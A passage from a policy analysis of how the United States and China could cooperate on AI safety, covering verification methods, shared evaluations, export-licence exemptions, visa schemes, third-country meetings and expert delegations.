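Verification methods check claims about an AI system or the equipment behind it. They are good candidates for cooperation because confirming a claim usually reveals less than investigating from scratch. If a developer says which data it used to train a model, a verifier only needs to confirm or refute that statement. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. The two governments also have a reason to develop these methods together, since each is more likely to trust a tool it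 helped build. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make a backdoor less likely to go undetected.

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, consist mostly of what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because countries and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

Evaluations are harder to share because a method for finding out what a model can do may also make it more capable. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Sharing infrastructure is even riskier in one respect, because a partner could use computing power meant for safety experiments to build something harmful.

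Bucknall and colleagues base these judgements on argument and examples, without estimating how likely each risk is or comparing the benefits of each area. Several of the 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum, help to organise AI safety dialogues, so one would expect them to favour cooperation. Their analysis suggests that the broad categories are too coarse for an exemption, which would have to list particular topics. For example, designing a device to check how much computing a company used could require detailed knowledge of American chips, even though the check itself sounds harmless.

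The Foreign Affairs essay recommends discussing how to run evaluations but withholding the specific methods that make a model misbehave. The two countries could compare how they organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, without exchanging the attacks. They could also discuss filters that block harmful answers, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, but explaining some AI safety measures may reveal how the models work.

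Joint research limited to the safest subjects would leave out some that would matter in an emergency. A shared definition of an incident would help the two governments decide when to call each other, and verification would help them trust what they were told. But an engineer explaining why a model had escaped would probably need to discuss its abilities and inner workings, the subjects that both works treat as most sensitive. Joint work on safer subjects could still help the people who would need to have that conversation get to know each other.

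Some joint safety research already takes place without an exemption. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

### A licence or written guidance

The Commerce Department could state in writing which safety exchanges need no licence, and could create a licence exception for some that do. Such guidance would mainly help Americans working with people at unlisted universities. Most of that work is already legal, but university lawyers may not approve it without an official statement. Only a licence or an exception would let Americans privately give confidential technology to people at BAAI or Zhipu. The Treasury would have to decide separately about anyone on the SDN list.

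The department has made similar allowances before. Its 2022 exception for technical standards lets Americans share some technology with listed organisations, and its 2019 clarification ended the IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers within days. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that the two countries can do joint safety research, incident reporting and red-team testing without having the same laws. He is arguing for cooperation more than drafting an exemption, and it is unclear whether anyone has formally asked the department for one.

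The main risk of a safety exemption is that researchers would describe ordinary AI development as safety work. An exception limited to incident reports, verification and protocols would be harder to abuse than one for "AI safety". Guidance seems to have the fewest downsides of the exemptions, since it could reduce universities' excess caution without releasing any controlled technology. An exception for listed organisations would face more opposition, particularly while the House committee wants tighter rules on working with them.

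### Visas for named meetings

The State Department could give priority to visa applicants invited to particular AI safety meetings and let one security check cover several trips. In 2005 it made a similar change for scientists in general, allowing a Visas Mantis security clearance to last up to a year for business visitors and up to four years for students. There is no public sign of such a scheme for AI safety meetings.

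A scheme like this would help people who regularly attend dialogues, and engineers who are invited only a few weeks ahead. People whom Proclamation 10043 bars from longer study or research visits are also eligible for a conference visa. For those longer visits, officials could use the proclamation's exemption for people whose entry serves the national interest.

Some visitors might gather intelligence, but they would have far less opportunity than Ding, who worked at Google for years and had access to its internal files. Hosts can also decide what a visitor sees during a three-day visit. The scheme would not remove Beijing's fear that the United States might detain its experts, so those Americans most want to meet might still stay at home.

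### Meetings in third countries

Organisers have already held AI safety meetings in Britain, Italy and Singapore. Meeting in a third country requires visas from the host country but no American exemption. For Chinese engineers, Singapore is probably easier than London, because Beijing's 2025 travel advice reportedly covered American allies too.

US export law still applies to Americans at meetings abroad, so giving controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Singapore can be as illegal as giving it to one in California. The security risk of moving meetings abroad is therefore fairly small. Such meetings suit scientists who can already travel, but do little for those whom China prevents from traveling.

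The Foreign Affairs essay suggests a variation in which Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced AI, discusses risk management with the United States and China separately. British officials could then still pass some information between the two governments when they were not talking to each other. But this would build ties between Britain and each country, and the Americans and Chinese might still not know each other.

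### Pre-approved travel from China

Chinese agencies could approve a list of engineers and scientists in advance for a year of safety meetings. This would cover the people the other exemptions are most likely to miss, such as senior engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would also allow a meeting within days of an accident.

In 2016 Beijing exempted academic trips by university and institute researchers from its quotas on official travel abroad. It has not announced anything similar for AI safety, and the newest controls are stricter.

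Beijing worries that engineers will reveal secrets or accept a job abroad. Americans would worry about candour, because Chinese officials would presumably choose people they trusted and might tell them what to say. Such people could still carry an authorised message or explain a public model.

The list would be more useful if the United States promised visas to the same people. For example, an engineer with an even chance of getting Chinese approval and an independent, even chance of getting an American visa in time could attend a workshop in San Francisco 25% of the time. If a visa exemption raised the second chance to 90%, they could attend 45% of the time. If China also raised its approval chance to 90%, they could attend 81% of the time. The new official AI dialogue would be an obvious place to agree on a joint list.

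### Official delegations

Both governments could sponsor delegations of technical experts. The Foreign Affairs essay says the Geneva talks of May 2024 failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats, who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. It proposes inviting people close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). "Failed" may be too harsh, since some observers credit those talks with the later agreement on nuclear weapons. But sending experts is sensible, because diplomats cannot explain why an AI model fails.

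Official delegations would include people whom their governments listen to, while many unofficial meetings do not. A sponsoring government could also promise participants that taking part would not damage their careers. However, governments can easily cancel a delegation when relations worsen, and its members may repeat official positions instead of saying what they think.

### Can chosen delegates replace friends made by chance?

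For an emergency next year, contacts between hand-picked delegates may be more useful than friendships between former classmates. Organisers can invite the people who now run the leading laboratories and advise each government, and the thousands of friendships between Chinese and American students would include very few of them.

Choosing the people who will matter in ten years is much harder. Suppose there are 1,000 promising AI doctoral students, ten of whom will later lead major laboratories, and a delegation has room for 50. Choosing at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Even if the organisers were ten times as likely as chance to pick each future leader, they would find only about five. If all 1,000 could study abroad, all ten would have a chance to make foreign friends. Yang Zhilin was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon a few years before he founded Moonshot AI, and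 a delegation of senior experts would have been very unlikely to include him.

Delegates also find it harder to become friends, because they usually have only a few days together, with a fixed agenda and colleagues listening. Students who share a laboratory for five years learn how the other person handles mistakes, which may be the best guide to whether to believe them in a crisis. Repeated meetings of the same delegates could partly make up for this, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue apparently has.

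Governments can also select people for longer, less supervised exchanges. In 1958 Moscow sent a small group of selected students to American universities. Those at Columbia included Alexander Yakovlev, who became one of the main architects of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms three decades later, and Oleg Kalugin, who was a KGB officer. Nobody could have known then how important Yakovlev would be, but a year in New York gave him time to get to know Americans outside official meetings. A year-long fellowship for young AI safety researchers might work the same way. It would carry more risk than a workshop, and the two governments would have to accept that some fellows might be spies.
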